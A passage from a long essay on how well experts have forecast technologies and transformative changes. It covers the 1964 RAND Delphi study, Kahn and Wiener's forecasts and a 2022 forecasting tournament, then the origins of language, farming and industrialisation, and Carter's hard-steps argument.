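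Bhabha had good evidence that fusion was feasible, because the Sun runs on it and American engineers had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That evidence didn't show how long it would take to confine the fuel in a power plant. Nuclear fission had gone from discovery to a reactor in four years and to a power station on the Soviet grid in less than 16. It was the obvious comparison but a weak guide, because it was a single case and fission is much easier. Neutrons split uranium at room temperature, whereas fusion fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees without touching the walls.

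Lack of money also helps explain why fusion missed its forecast dates. In 1976 the American government's energy research agency published a plan that projected a demonstration plant in about 1990 at the highest level of funding, and no plant ever at the lowest. American spending later fell below even the lowest level. Supporters of fusion sometimes cite this to excuse the missed dates. That is a fair defence of forecasts that were conditional on funding, but Bhabha's was not, and nobody knows whether the plan would have worked at the highest level.

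### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken doubts into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford as an example of the second.

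Newcomb's argument fits the description of a failure of nerve reasonably well, since anyone in 1901 could have checked it against Langley's model or Lilienthal's glides. Rutherford's fits a failure of imagination reasonably well, because uranium fission was unknown in 1933 and nobody could have found a mistake in his figures. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A forecaster can guard against a failure of nerve by reworking the calculation and asking which assumptions a clever designer could avoid, but the only protection against a failure of imagination is to assign some probability to discoveries that nobody can describe yet.

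How much probability to keep is harder to decide. A forecaster who keeps a lot for every proposal will have to take perpetual motion seriously. Forecasters should keep less for a proposal that breaks a well-tested law, because it needs a discovery that overturns the law. Nuclear power needed only a reaction with a better yield, so Rutherford should have left more room for surprise than a physicist judging a perpetual motion machine.

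Clarke's scheme covers only doubts that turned out to be wrong, so it leaves out Bhabha, whose forecast was too bold, and sceptics who were right.

### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Many collections of embarrassing predictions include expert doubts about flight and nuclear energy. The people who compile them leave out the doubts that proved right, so the collections cannot show that expert doubt is worthless, though readers often conclude that it is.

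Suppose experts consider 200 proposed technologies. They doubt 100, of which 10 arrive, and endorse the other 100, of which 60 arrive. Their doubt is informative, since a technology they doubt has a 10% chance of arriving, compared with 60% for one they endorse. Someone could still collect ten confident dismissals of technologies that now exist. The collection would look the same if experts had doubted only those ten technologies and been wrong every time.

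Newcomb's article contains doubts that no collection repeats. He ridiculed an expedition that Congress had funded to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky, a method that does not work. He also described how mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, until others proved it impossible with compass and straightedge. He used these cases to attack the argument that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". That argument is bad even though Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes.

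Collectors also shorten what they quote. The headline of IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* omits the editorial's condition about weight and strength. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* is fairer than most, because it concedes that Langley's machine was a fiasco and that it flew only after another engineer redesigned it years later, and then barely. The editorial was therefore right about Langley's machine, even though it was wrong about flight.

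A fair test would start with a list of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known, and would count all of them.

### The 1964 RAND study

The best-known early list is in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, the organisers report the spread of answers and some reasons for unusual ones, and the experts may revise their estimates. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents worked for or advised RAND. They formed six panels, on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, each of which went through four rounds.

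For most technologies, the researchers recorded the year by which each respondent saw a 50% chance of arrival. The last point on the charts stood for either the year 3000 or never, so the charts don't distinguish respondents who thought a technology impossible from those who expected it in a thousand years.

Recording only the 50% year also hides smaller doubts about feasibility. Suppose one respondent gives a technology a 30% chance of never arriving and otherwise expects a hazard rate of 2% a year, while another is certain it will arrive but expects a rate of 1.1% a year. Both would give the same 50% year, 63 years away. Asking for the 90% year would separate them, because the second respondent would name a date about 208 years away and the first could not name one.

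Gordon and Helmer did ask three of the panels for that second date, the year by which a development was 90% likely. For developments that the panels expected by 2000, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. With a constant hazard rate, it would be 3.3 times as far. The respondents therefore saw little chance that these technologies would never arrive, and they were fairly sure of the dates.

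They were much less sure of the more exotic proposals. In the table below, "never" includes the year 3000, and the range covers the middle half of the answers. Where the range ends in "never", at least a quarter of respondents gave that answer.

| Proposed development | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military force on the Moon | Never | 1999 to never | None |
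| Strategic military fleet orbiting the Sun | Never | 2500 to never | None |
| Crewed bombardment fleet orbiting the Earth | 2500 | 1990 to never | None |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997 to never | Not achieved in people |
| Breeding intelligent animals for simple labour | 2020 | 2020 to never | Not achieved |
| Commercial rocket transport around the world | 2000 | 1985 to never | No service |

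None of the six has arrived, so the respondents who answered "never" have been right so far. This only weakly supports "never" in the strict sense, since 62 years is short compared with the thousand or so that the same answer covered. Respondents' reasons for doubt also varied. Gordon and Helmer noted strong disagreement with the idea of military fleets in deep space, which suggests that many respondents doubted whether anyone would want one. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reports that Pentagon researchers have implanted information in mice, so doubt about the brain forecast looks less secure than it did.

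At least a quarter of the panel said that gravity would never be controlled, but the median date was before 2100. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel had not rejected the idea outright. Nobody has found a way to control gravity or any good reason to think that one exists, so the majority was probably too optimistic.

Most of the panel expected doctors to be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, with a median date of 2000. A minority said this would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach. In 2000 a French team reported successful gene therapy in infants with an inherited immune deficiency. The team modified cells from the infants' bone marrow, so it did not need to reach the embryo. The minority had assumed that only one route existed, much as Rutherford had.

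The panel on weapons suggested 58 developments, and the organisers dropped 26 because most respondents thought them infeasible, ineffective, or both. The main report gives no dates for these 26, so nobody can count how many of the doubts were right. Even a careful study can therefore lose evidence of correct doubts, which collections of bad predictions also leave out.

### What a "hit" can hide

Decades later, Gordon (2016), one of the study's organisers, reviewed the results in *The Delphi Method* and listed 13 forecasts as on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and synthetic proteins. The "big misses" include fusion power, a general immunisation against infectious disease, limited control of the weather, a crewed landing on Mars, and world population, which the panel forecast at about 5.1 billion for 2000, a billion too low. Gordon calls the review cursory, and it has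 no fixed rule for how close a date had to be to count as on target.

The lack of a rule matters because his list of successes includes automatic translation. The science panel placed it between 1971 and 1975, but useful translation of ordinary text took decades longer. The same panel placed lasers in the X-ray and gamma-ray range between 1983 and 1986. American physicists demonstrated an X-ray laser in 1984, but nobody has yet built a gamma-ray one. The panel used the same method to forecast fusion power, with a median of 1986 and a middle range of 1980 to 2000, and that median was too early by at least 40 years.

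Computing forecasts were often too early as well. The automation panel gave 1990 as its median date for a machine that could understand the questions in a standard intelligence test and score above 150. AI systems reached that kind of performance only in the 2020s. Space forecasters wrongly assumed that budgets would stay high. The combined forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984.

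Agreement among the experts did not guarantee accuracy. Between rounds, the spread of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths its original width, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not tell whether the respondents had learned from each other or only moved towards the majority. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), a study of another Delphi exercise, went back to people who had made forecasts in 1969 and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic and that many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

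Japan has the longest official record of technology forecasts. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since the early 1970s, covering hundreds of topics each time. Researchers at its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy later asked specialists to classify the topics in the older surveys as realised, partly realised or not realised. Roughly two-thirds of the topics in the early surveys had been at least partly realised, but fewer than a third had been fully realised. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how much partly realised topics count. Because the specialists scored the surveys decades later, a technology that arrived ten years late could count as a success.

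### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges rated 100 forecasts from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a forecast that made them wonder what the futurists had been thinking. About 45 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among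 the worst.

The scale had separate ratings for "not yet" (3) and "just wrong" (4), which is close to the difference between a technology that is late and one that will never arrive. Averaging the ratings can hide this difference, because a forecast gets a 3 if all eight judges rate it "not yet", but also if four rate it a success (2) and four rate it "just wrong".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive by 2000, and finds support for this in their second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances of about 17% to 83%. This suggests that they gave each of their 100 "very likely" innovations a chance above 83%. The success rate was 45%, so on this reading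 they were severely overconfident. They were still overconfident if "very likely" meant only 65–90%.

They also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Like the RAND charts, that phrase leaves open whether they doubted the date or the possibility.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to long, steady falls in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a similar result in 2018. They asked experts to assess 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 and found that overall accuracy was quite high, but that forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon.

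Kahn and Wiener did well by expecting more and cheaper computing, but the RAND panel went wrong when it forecast what computers would be able to understand, as in its dates for translation and intelligence tests. We therefore can't conclude that experts forecast information technology well and physical technology badly.

### How weak the evidence is

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed studies of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that the studies show little about how well people can forecast over such periods. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score with confidence. Hardly any came with probabilities, so nobody can check whether events called 70% likely happened 70% of the time. It is also hard to judge how difficult a forecast was at the time. Many forecasters may also have cared more about provoking thought or raising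 money than about being accurate.

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's innovations. Getting 45 out of 100 right was impressive foresight if informed people would have given the average item a 20% chance, but poor if they would have given it 70%.

These lists are also of limited use for evaluating doubt, because most of them consist of things that somebody expected to arrive. The forecasts that failed were therefore too optimistic. They can give us reason to trust confident forecasts of arrival less, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a forecast of "never" comes true. To measure that, forecasters would have to record the technologies they reject, with probabilities and reasons, as Gordon and Helmer did for only a few.

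### Forecasts scored in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest on threats to humanity, avoids several of these problems. Participants gave numerical forecasts on questions with agreed rules for deciding the answers, and the organisers kept every forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between June and October 2022 and scored those that had come due by mid-2025.

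AI progress surprised both groups of participants. The table gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
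| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad question asked when AI would reach gold, so the low figures mainly reflect doubts about timing. The result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly four (8.6% to 2.3%). This is useful evidence, but it does not refute the lower forecast, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. The other three results point the same way, but the four are not independent. The same advances in language models lay behind all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would have missed all four.

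Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

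These results make it hard to recommend general scepticism or general optimism. A forecaster who responded to the hydrogen result by making every estimate more cautious would have done worse on AI. Making every estimate bolder after the Olympiad result would have led to worse forecasts for carbon capture.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so the participants were not simply careless.

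Predicting no change is usually right, but it always misses the first time something happens. Someone who had predicted every January that nobody would fly a powered aeroplane that year would have been right every time until 1903, and that record would have given no warning that the 1903 prediction would be wrong.

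## Language, agriculture and industrialisation as transformative changes

Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, note that people lived mainly by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. A forecaster in that period who expected the next thousand years to resemble the last would also have been right almost every time, but would have missed the beginning of farming.

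Two tests help distinguish a transformative change from an important invention. First, once the change has spread, most people do different work from their ancestors. Second, either the number of people an area can support or the amount each person produces has risen many times over. Farming meets both tests, since it turned most hunters and gatherers into farmers and let world population grow from a few million to several hundred million. Industrialisation also meets both. About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, compared with under 2% today, and each worker now produces far more.

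The bow and arrow was important but fails both tests. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, think that few single inventions would even double how many people an area can feed. If one did, a population able to grow by 1% a year would come within 1% of the new limit in about 460 years, and its members would still be hunters. The printing press changed how Europeans spread knowledge, but three centuries later most of them still worked on the land.

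Language fits the definition less well, because nobody can measure the size or output of the population before it. It still belongs on the list because every later way of producing things depends on people passing on detailed knowledge.

| | Language | Agriculture | Industrialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Probably at least 135,000 years ago, perhaps over 500,000 | About 12,000 to 11,000 years ago | Britain, between about 1750 and 1850 |
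| Time taken | Unknown | Thousands of years in each region | About a century in Britain |
| Known independent origins | One | At least 11 | One |
| Signs beforehand | Slow, irregular changes in stone tools | Villages living partly on wild cereals | Better machines, but little growth in output per person |

### Language

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers date it indirectly. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, start from the fact that every human population has full language. If the capacity had developed after the ancestors of living people first split into separate populations, some groups today should lack language or communicate in a fundamentally different way. No such group exists, so the capacity must be older than the split.

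The first split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies that dated this split, published between 2007 and 2023. Their ranges run from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the median estimate is about 135,000, give or take 20,000.

The capacity existed by this date at the latest, and it could be much older. Even this limit is less secure than the 20,000-year margin suggests, because the argument depends on the populations having stopped interbreeding when they split. One of the 15 studies, by Ragsdale and colleagues in 2023, describes early African populations that kept exchanging migrants. A useful genetic change could therefore have arisen in one population after the split and spread to the others through interbreeding.

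Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the spread of modern behaviour. From about 100,000 years ago, people in Africa began routinely using pigments, wearing shell ornaments and engraving patterns on ochre and ostrich eggshell. Many archaeologists think people developed these habits gradually, and Miyagawa and colleagues allow that language may only have sped up a process already under way. The engravings can't settle the question because they don't show whether the people who made them could speak.

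Drawing on genetics, fossils and archaeology, Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue in *On the antiquity of language* that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which they and modern humans inherited from a common ancestor about half a million years ago. They reject the idea that a single sudden mutation produced language. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* sketches even earlier stages, which it describes as speculative, beginning about three million years ago with ape-like ancestors who may have used calls to refer to things.

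A sudden, late origin of language is the least convincing of these possibilities. Some archaeologists have proposed it because art flourished about 40,000 years ago. As *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out, most of the evidence for this flourishing comes from Europe, and people had already spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago. A later genetic change would have had to reach all of them. If language developed in stages, it has no single starting date, and the transition may have taken hundreds of thousands of years.

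As far as anyone knows, the biological capacity for language evolved only once. Neanderthal speech would not count as a second origin if Neanderthals and modern humans inherited the capacity from a common ancestor. But people who have the capacity can create new languages quickly. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a complete sign language within a few years of coming together in schools in the 1970s and 1980s.

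An outside observer shortly before language emerged would have had little reason to expect it, because extending the trend in technology would have predicted more stone tools. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. According to *The mystery of language evolution*, refinements to such tools came only sporadically, with no pattern of continual improvement until very recently.

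### The many beginnings of farming

Farming is much easier to date, because crops and livestock leave remains that differ from those of their wild relatives. People began to domesticate plants and animals for food about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. Larson and colleagues find two main periods of domestication, about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

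By one count, domestication began independently in at least 11 regions. In 2001 Richerson and colleagues listed seven well-understood centres and two disputed ones, and thought the list unlikely to double. A 2025 map from New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World, *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication*, has more than twice as many centres as their list. The total depends heavily on what counts as "nearly" independent. People who domesticate a local plant after hearing about farming from their neighbours have not invented farming, but their crops may look the same to an archaeologist as those of people who did.

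The evidence for some of the origins is strong. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers, marsh elder and a local squash about 6,000 years ago. Maize, the main Mexican crop, did not arrive until about 4,000 years later. Richerson and colleagues also found no sign that any of the well-understood centres had farming neighbours when domestication began there.

The change was slow wherever it happened. Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones keep them until they are threshed. Larson and colleagues report that in wheat, barley and rice this trait took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal. Farmers probably caused it by accident, since cutting stalks with a sickle collects more seeds from plants that keep them. Other crops could change faster. One American squash had lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication.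 *Human-Plant Coevolution* describes evidence that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticated forms began to spread.

An observer looking at the whole world 12,000 years ago would have seen little in the past to suggest that transformative change was coming. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited technological progress over tens of thousands of years. There were better clues in the Near East, where the Natufians, who lived there from about 14,500 years ago, had settled villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. A perceptive visitor might have predicted that their descendants would eat more cereals, but would probably not have foreseen that they would build cities.

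### Was farming impossible in the ice age?

Richerson and colleagues explain the timing of agriculture by arguing that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory afterwards.

The argument that farming was impossible during the last ice age rests on climate. Farmers depend on a few kinds of plant in one place, so they need the climate to be fairly similar from year to year. Ice cores from Greenland show that the ice-age climate swung sharply, sometimes within a decade or two. The sea temperature off California varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since. Richerson and colleagues suggest that disasters which now strike farmers once a century might have struck once a decade. Much of the world was also drier, and the air held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so plants grew less. People needed thousands of years to develop farming,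 and no stable period lasted that long until the one that began about 11,600 years ago.

Competition then made farming hard to avoid. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers can outnumber their neighbours and buy, crowd or force them out. Farming also spreads when the neighbours take it up themselves.

Richerson and colleagues argue that population grows far too quickly to explain when farming began. An older explanation held that population had slowly built up until people had to grow food. Richerson and colleagues use the logistic equation, in which growth slows as a population approaches the limit its food supply can support. Growing at up to 1% a year, 10,000 people could have nearly filled Europe, Africa and Asia with hunter-gatherers in about 1,400 years. Land shortages should therefore have pushed people towards farming tens of thousands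 of years earlier.

*The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence of small-scale trial cultivation 23,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age, at Ohalo II on the shore of the Sea of Galilee. People could evidently tend plants in that climate, at least in one favourable place, but no lasting farming society followed for more than 10,000 years. This is consistent with the claim that the climate kept people from coming to depend on crops, but not with the stronger claim that nobody could grow any.

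The previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is harder to explain. Some records suggest its climate was stable for about 10,000 years, yet nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues reply that people then were probably not capable of developing farming, and that the climate may have been less stable than today's. If Miyagawa and colleagues are right, people already had the capacity for language, so language and a good climate would not have been enough to produce farming. Better climate records for that period would help test these explanations.

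The evidence for "compulsory" is also mixed. Most hunter-gatherers outside the coldest and driest places eventually gave way to farmers, but Aboriginal Australians and the peoples of California had not adopted farming when Europeans arrived. In Japan, the Jomon people had pottery and settled villages by about 11,000 years ago, but intensive farming came only with imported rice some 8,500 years later. Farming also retreated from parts of the American Great Basin after a brief expansion. Since "the long run" has no deadline, someone can explain any exception by saying it needed more time. The evidence supports the more modest claim that the trend was strong and rarely reversed.

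### When feasibility depends on the date

Farming is a hard case for the distinction between feasibility doubt and timescale doubt. If Richerson and colleagues are right, someone who said 20,000 years ago that people could not live by farming would have been correct. The laws of nature allowed farming, but the climate of that time made it impossible, so the statement became false only when the climate changed.

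A hypothetical observer 12,000 years ago might have started with a 30% chance that farming could never work, and otherwise expected a one in 10,000 chance each year that it would begin. Knowing that people with modern abilities had lived for 30,000 years without farming, the observer would have raised the 30% to about 90%, shortly before farming began in several parts of the world.

The observer's mistake is to treat all 30,000 years as opportunities for farming to begin. If the climate ruled out farming throughout, those years were evidence about the climate, not about farming. Asking what was preventing farming, and whether it might change, would have led to a better forecast, such as "not while the weather is like this", although nobody could have known when the weather would settle. A technology can also become infeasible again if conditions change. Richerson and colleagues warn that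 a return to ice-age climate instability would put present-day agriculture at risk.

### The slow start of industrialisation

Deane, in *The first industrial revolution*, places the British transition between 1750 and 1850 and stresses that nobody planned or foresaw it. It was also hard to see while it was happening. Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.1% a year between 1780 and 1801. In 1985 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts lowered the figure to about 0.35%, and he and Knick Harley defended similar estimates in 1992. Over those 21 years, output per person would have risen by about 25% at the older rate and by less than 8% at the newer one. Wrigley (2003) reports Crafts's conclusion that the supposed spurt after about 1785 was an illusion, and adds that later work has strengthened such doubts.

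Overall growth can be slow despite dramatic inventions, because the industries that changed fastest were small at first. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 8% a year adds only 0.4 percentage points to total growth. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, describes advances in cotton, iron, steam power, shipping, railways and agriculture after 1760 that together more than doubled the productivity of the economy. The date of an invention can be a poor guide to the date of the transformation. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, notes the long delay before steam power had any significant effect on productivity.

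Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, estimate when each country's transition began by working backwards from the recent share of its workers in agriculture. In their model, all workers farm until the transition begins, and the share then falls by a constant percentage each year. If 5% of a country's workers farmed in 1950 and the share was falling by 2.2% a year, it would have been 100% about 136 years earlier, which puts the start in 1814. Their estimates are 1812 for Britain, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India, and output growth did rise after the British and American dates. But only about a third of British workers still farmed in 1812, so the British date is better evidence of when growth began to accelerate than of when people began to leave the land.

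### Why leading economists expected growth to level off

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo lived through the beginning of this transition and did not expect growth to continue indefinitely. Smith thought a country could acquire all the wealth its land and situation allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow food. Ricardo argued that farmers would have to cultivate worse and worse land to feed more people, raising rents and lowering profits until investment stopped.

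Their reasoning fitted the evidence they had. In the farming part of Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model, output per person grows at the rate

(1 − α)z − αn,

where z is the growth rate of productivity, n is the growth rate of population, and α measures how strongly the fixed supply of land holds back output. With α at one-third, productivity growing by 0.3% a year and population by 0.6%, the two terms cancel. Farmers keep improving their methods, but nobody gets richer.

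The model also includes a second technology that needs no land. Nobody uses it until a worker can produce as much with it as by joining the workers on the farms. Until then, it can improve for decades without affecting national output, so a forecaster who studied only output figures would see no sign of it. Ricardo published his main work in 1817, five years after the model's date for the start of the British transition.

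The historian E. A. Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that the limit the classical economists described is real for an economy that gets its food, fuel and raw materials from plants and animals, because all of these need land. Coal removed much of that limit. By about 1850, replacing England's coal with firewood would have taken a forest roughly one and a half times the size of the country. Smith and Ricardo knew about coal but did not realise that it could free production from its dependence on land. They were right about the economy they knew, much as Rutherford was right about the nuclear reactions he had measured.

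### Chance and inevitability

Historians have long asked why industrialisation began in western Europe, and why Britain was first. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1977), Crafts challenged the assumption that Britain must have had some decisive advantage. If important inventions depend partly on luck, France might have had a similar chance of industrialising first. W. W. Rostow replied the following year in *No Random Walk*.

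Crafts's point is sound in terms of probability. Suppose one historian thinks Britain had a 70% chance of industrialising first and another thinks it had only a 30% chance. A reader who considers the two views equally likely should, after learning that Britain was first, give the first historian's view a 70% chance of being right. That single result is weak evidence, so the case for a British advantage has to come from other evidence, such as wages, coal supplies or the number of skilled mechanics.

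In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, O'Brien credits Kenneth Pomeranz with first asking why England did not follow the path of the Yangzi Delta, a rich and densely populated part of China. Pomeranz argued that the two regions were similar until well into the eighteenth century, and that England escaped the limits on its growth mainly through conveniently located coal and access to land in the Americas. Later estimates of wages and output suggest that the Yangzi Delta had fallen behind earlier than he first thought, which weakens the case that England pulled ahead late and by luck.

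Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on ideas. He argues that many earlier inventions led to little further progress because nobody understood enough about why they worked to keep improving them. From the seventeenth century, European scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared useful knowledge, and Europe's political divisions made it hard for any one ruler to silence them. He does not regard this culture as inevitable. Song China in the eleventh century and the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth both had impressive growth that faded, which supports his view that prosperity alone was not enough to sustain growth.

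The economist Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) gives more reason to expect industrialisation eventually. It models a virtuous circle in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow the population to grow further, which helps to explain why growth might take off at some point. But Jones's simulations also suggest that the most important single factor was arguably a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which helps to explain the timing.

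Someone could believe that an industrial revolution was almost certain to happen somewhere, but that it happened in Britain around 1800 by accident. Historians cannot tell from the British case whether that is true, because they have no other independent case to compare it with.

### What repeated origins can show

The independent origins of farming help show how likely it was to develop. Suppose 20 isolated regions had suitable land and plants, and each had the same chance of developing farming after the ice age. The probability of 11 or more independent origins would be less than one in a million billion if that chance were 1%, and about 41% if it were 50%. Even with a generous allowance for mistakes in the archaeology, farming cannot have been a rare accident in every region.

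Suppose that farming had begun in only one of the 20 regions, and that historians were asking about it because it had begun somewhere. If each region had a 1% chance, the probability of exactly one origin, given at least one, would be 91%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the probability would be almost 100%. These probabilities are similar, so a single origin would do little to show whether farming was unlikely or extremely unlikely to begin.

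The separate origins of farming may also share a cause. Farming began in several regions within a few thousand years, after tens of thousands of years without it, and this clustering is evidence that a worldwide change made it possible. The repeated origins show that farming was likely for modern humans in a stable, warm climate, but not that such people or such a climate were likely.

A single origin does not prove that an event was improbable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give three possible explanations for an event that seems to have happened only once in the history of life. It may have been improbable. The first success may have prevented others by taking the available space or changing the environment. Or it may have happened several times, but all except one of the lineages died out and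 left no trace.

They illustrate the last possibility with the single-celled organism *Paulinella*. The ancestors of plants acquired the structures they use for photosynthesis by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have discovered this second origin.

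For industrialisation, the most plausible of the three explanations is that the first success prevented others. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from the Near East to the Atlantic coast of Europe, and oceans kept it from reaching the Americas, so people elsewhere had time to develop it themselves. British industrial methods reached Belgium, France and the United States within decades, so nobody can know whether another country would have industrialised on its own in 1900 or 2100. The single independent case of industrialisation is therefore better evidence of how fast industry spread than of how hard it was to start.

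### Observer selection

Language poses a further problem, because only beings with language can discuss how likely it was to evolve. Suppose that on one theory language evolves on half of all planets with ape-like animals, and on another it evolves on one in a million of them. On either theory, everyone who raises the question belongs to a species with language, so the fact that language evolved here gives them no reason to prefer the first theory. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

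Some philosophers do not accept this conclusion, because they hold that we should favour theories on which more observers exist, since such theories make our own existence less surprising. That rule would favour the theory on which language is common. But it also favours almost any theory on which the universe contains a huge number of people, however weak the other evidence for that theory, and many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the rule.

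The effect is weaker for the later transitions. People could think and talk about the future for at least 100,000 years before farming, and did. Smith and Malthus wrote about economic growth before industrialisation had transformed Britain. A world without industry would still have had economists who could note its absence, so the rise of industry is more informative than the rise of language.

### Hard steps

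The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival is still evidence, even if the arrival itself is not. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter compared the length of this steady period with the average time intelligent life would take to evolve without a deadline. If evolution typically took much less time, we should expect the Earth to be much younger. If the two times were about equal, it would be a coincidence, since he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the physics of stars. He concluded that intelligent life usually needs far longer than its star allows. It therefore appears on very few planets, and where it does, it must evolve before the deadline and will often do so late.

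Carter explained the long wait by "hard steps", which his later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". If a step takes 100 billion years on average, it has about a 1% chance of happening within the first billion years and about a 2% chance within the first two billion. When n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the few planets where they all happen in time, the last one comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available period.

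One step gives an average of 50% and two steps give 67%, so Carter at first proposed one or two. Scientists have since estimated that complex life on Earth may last only another 1 to 1.9 billion years. The 4.6 billion years before our arrival would then be 71% to 82% of the total, close to the average for two to five steps. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single planet, and any one planet can differ widely from the average.

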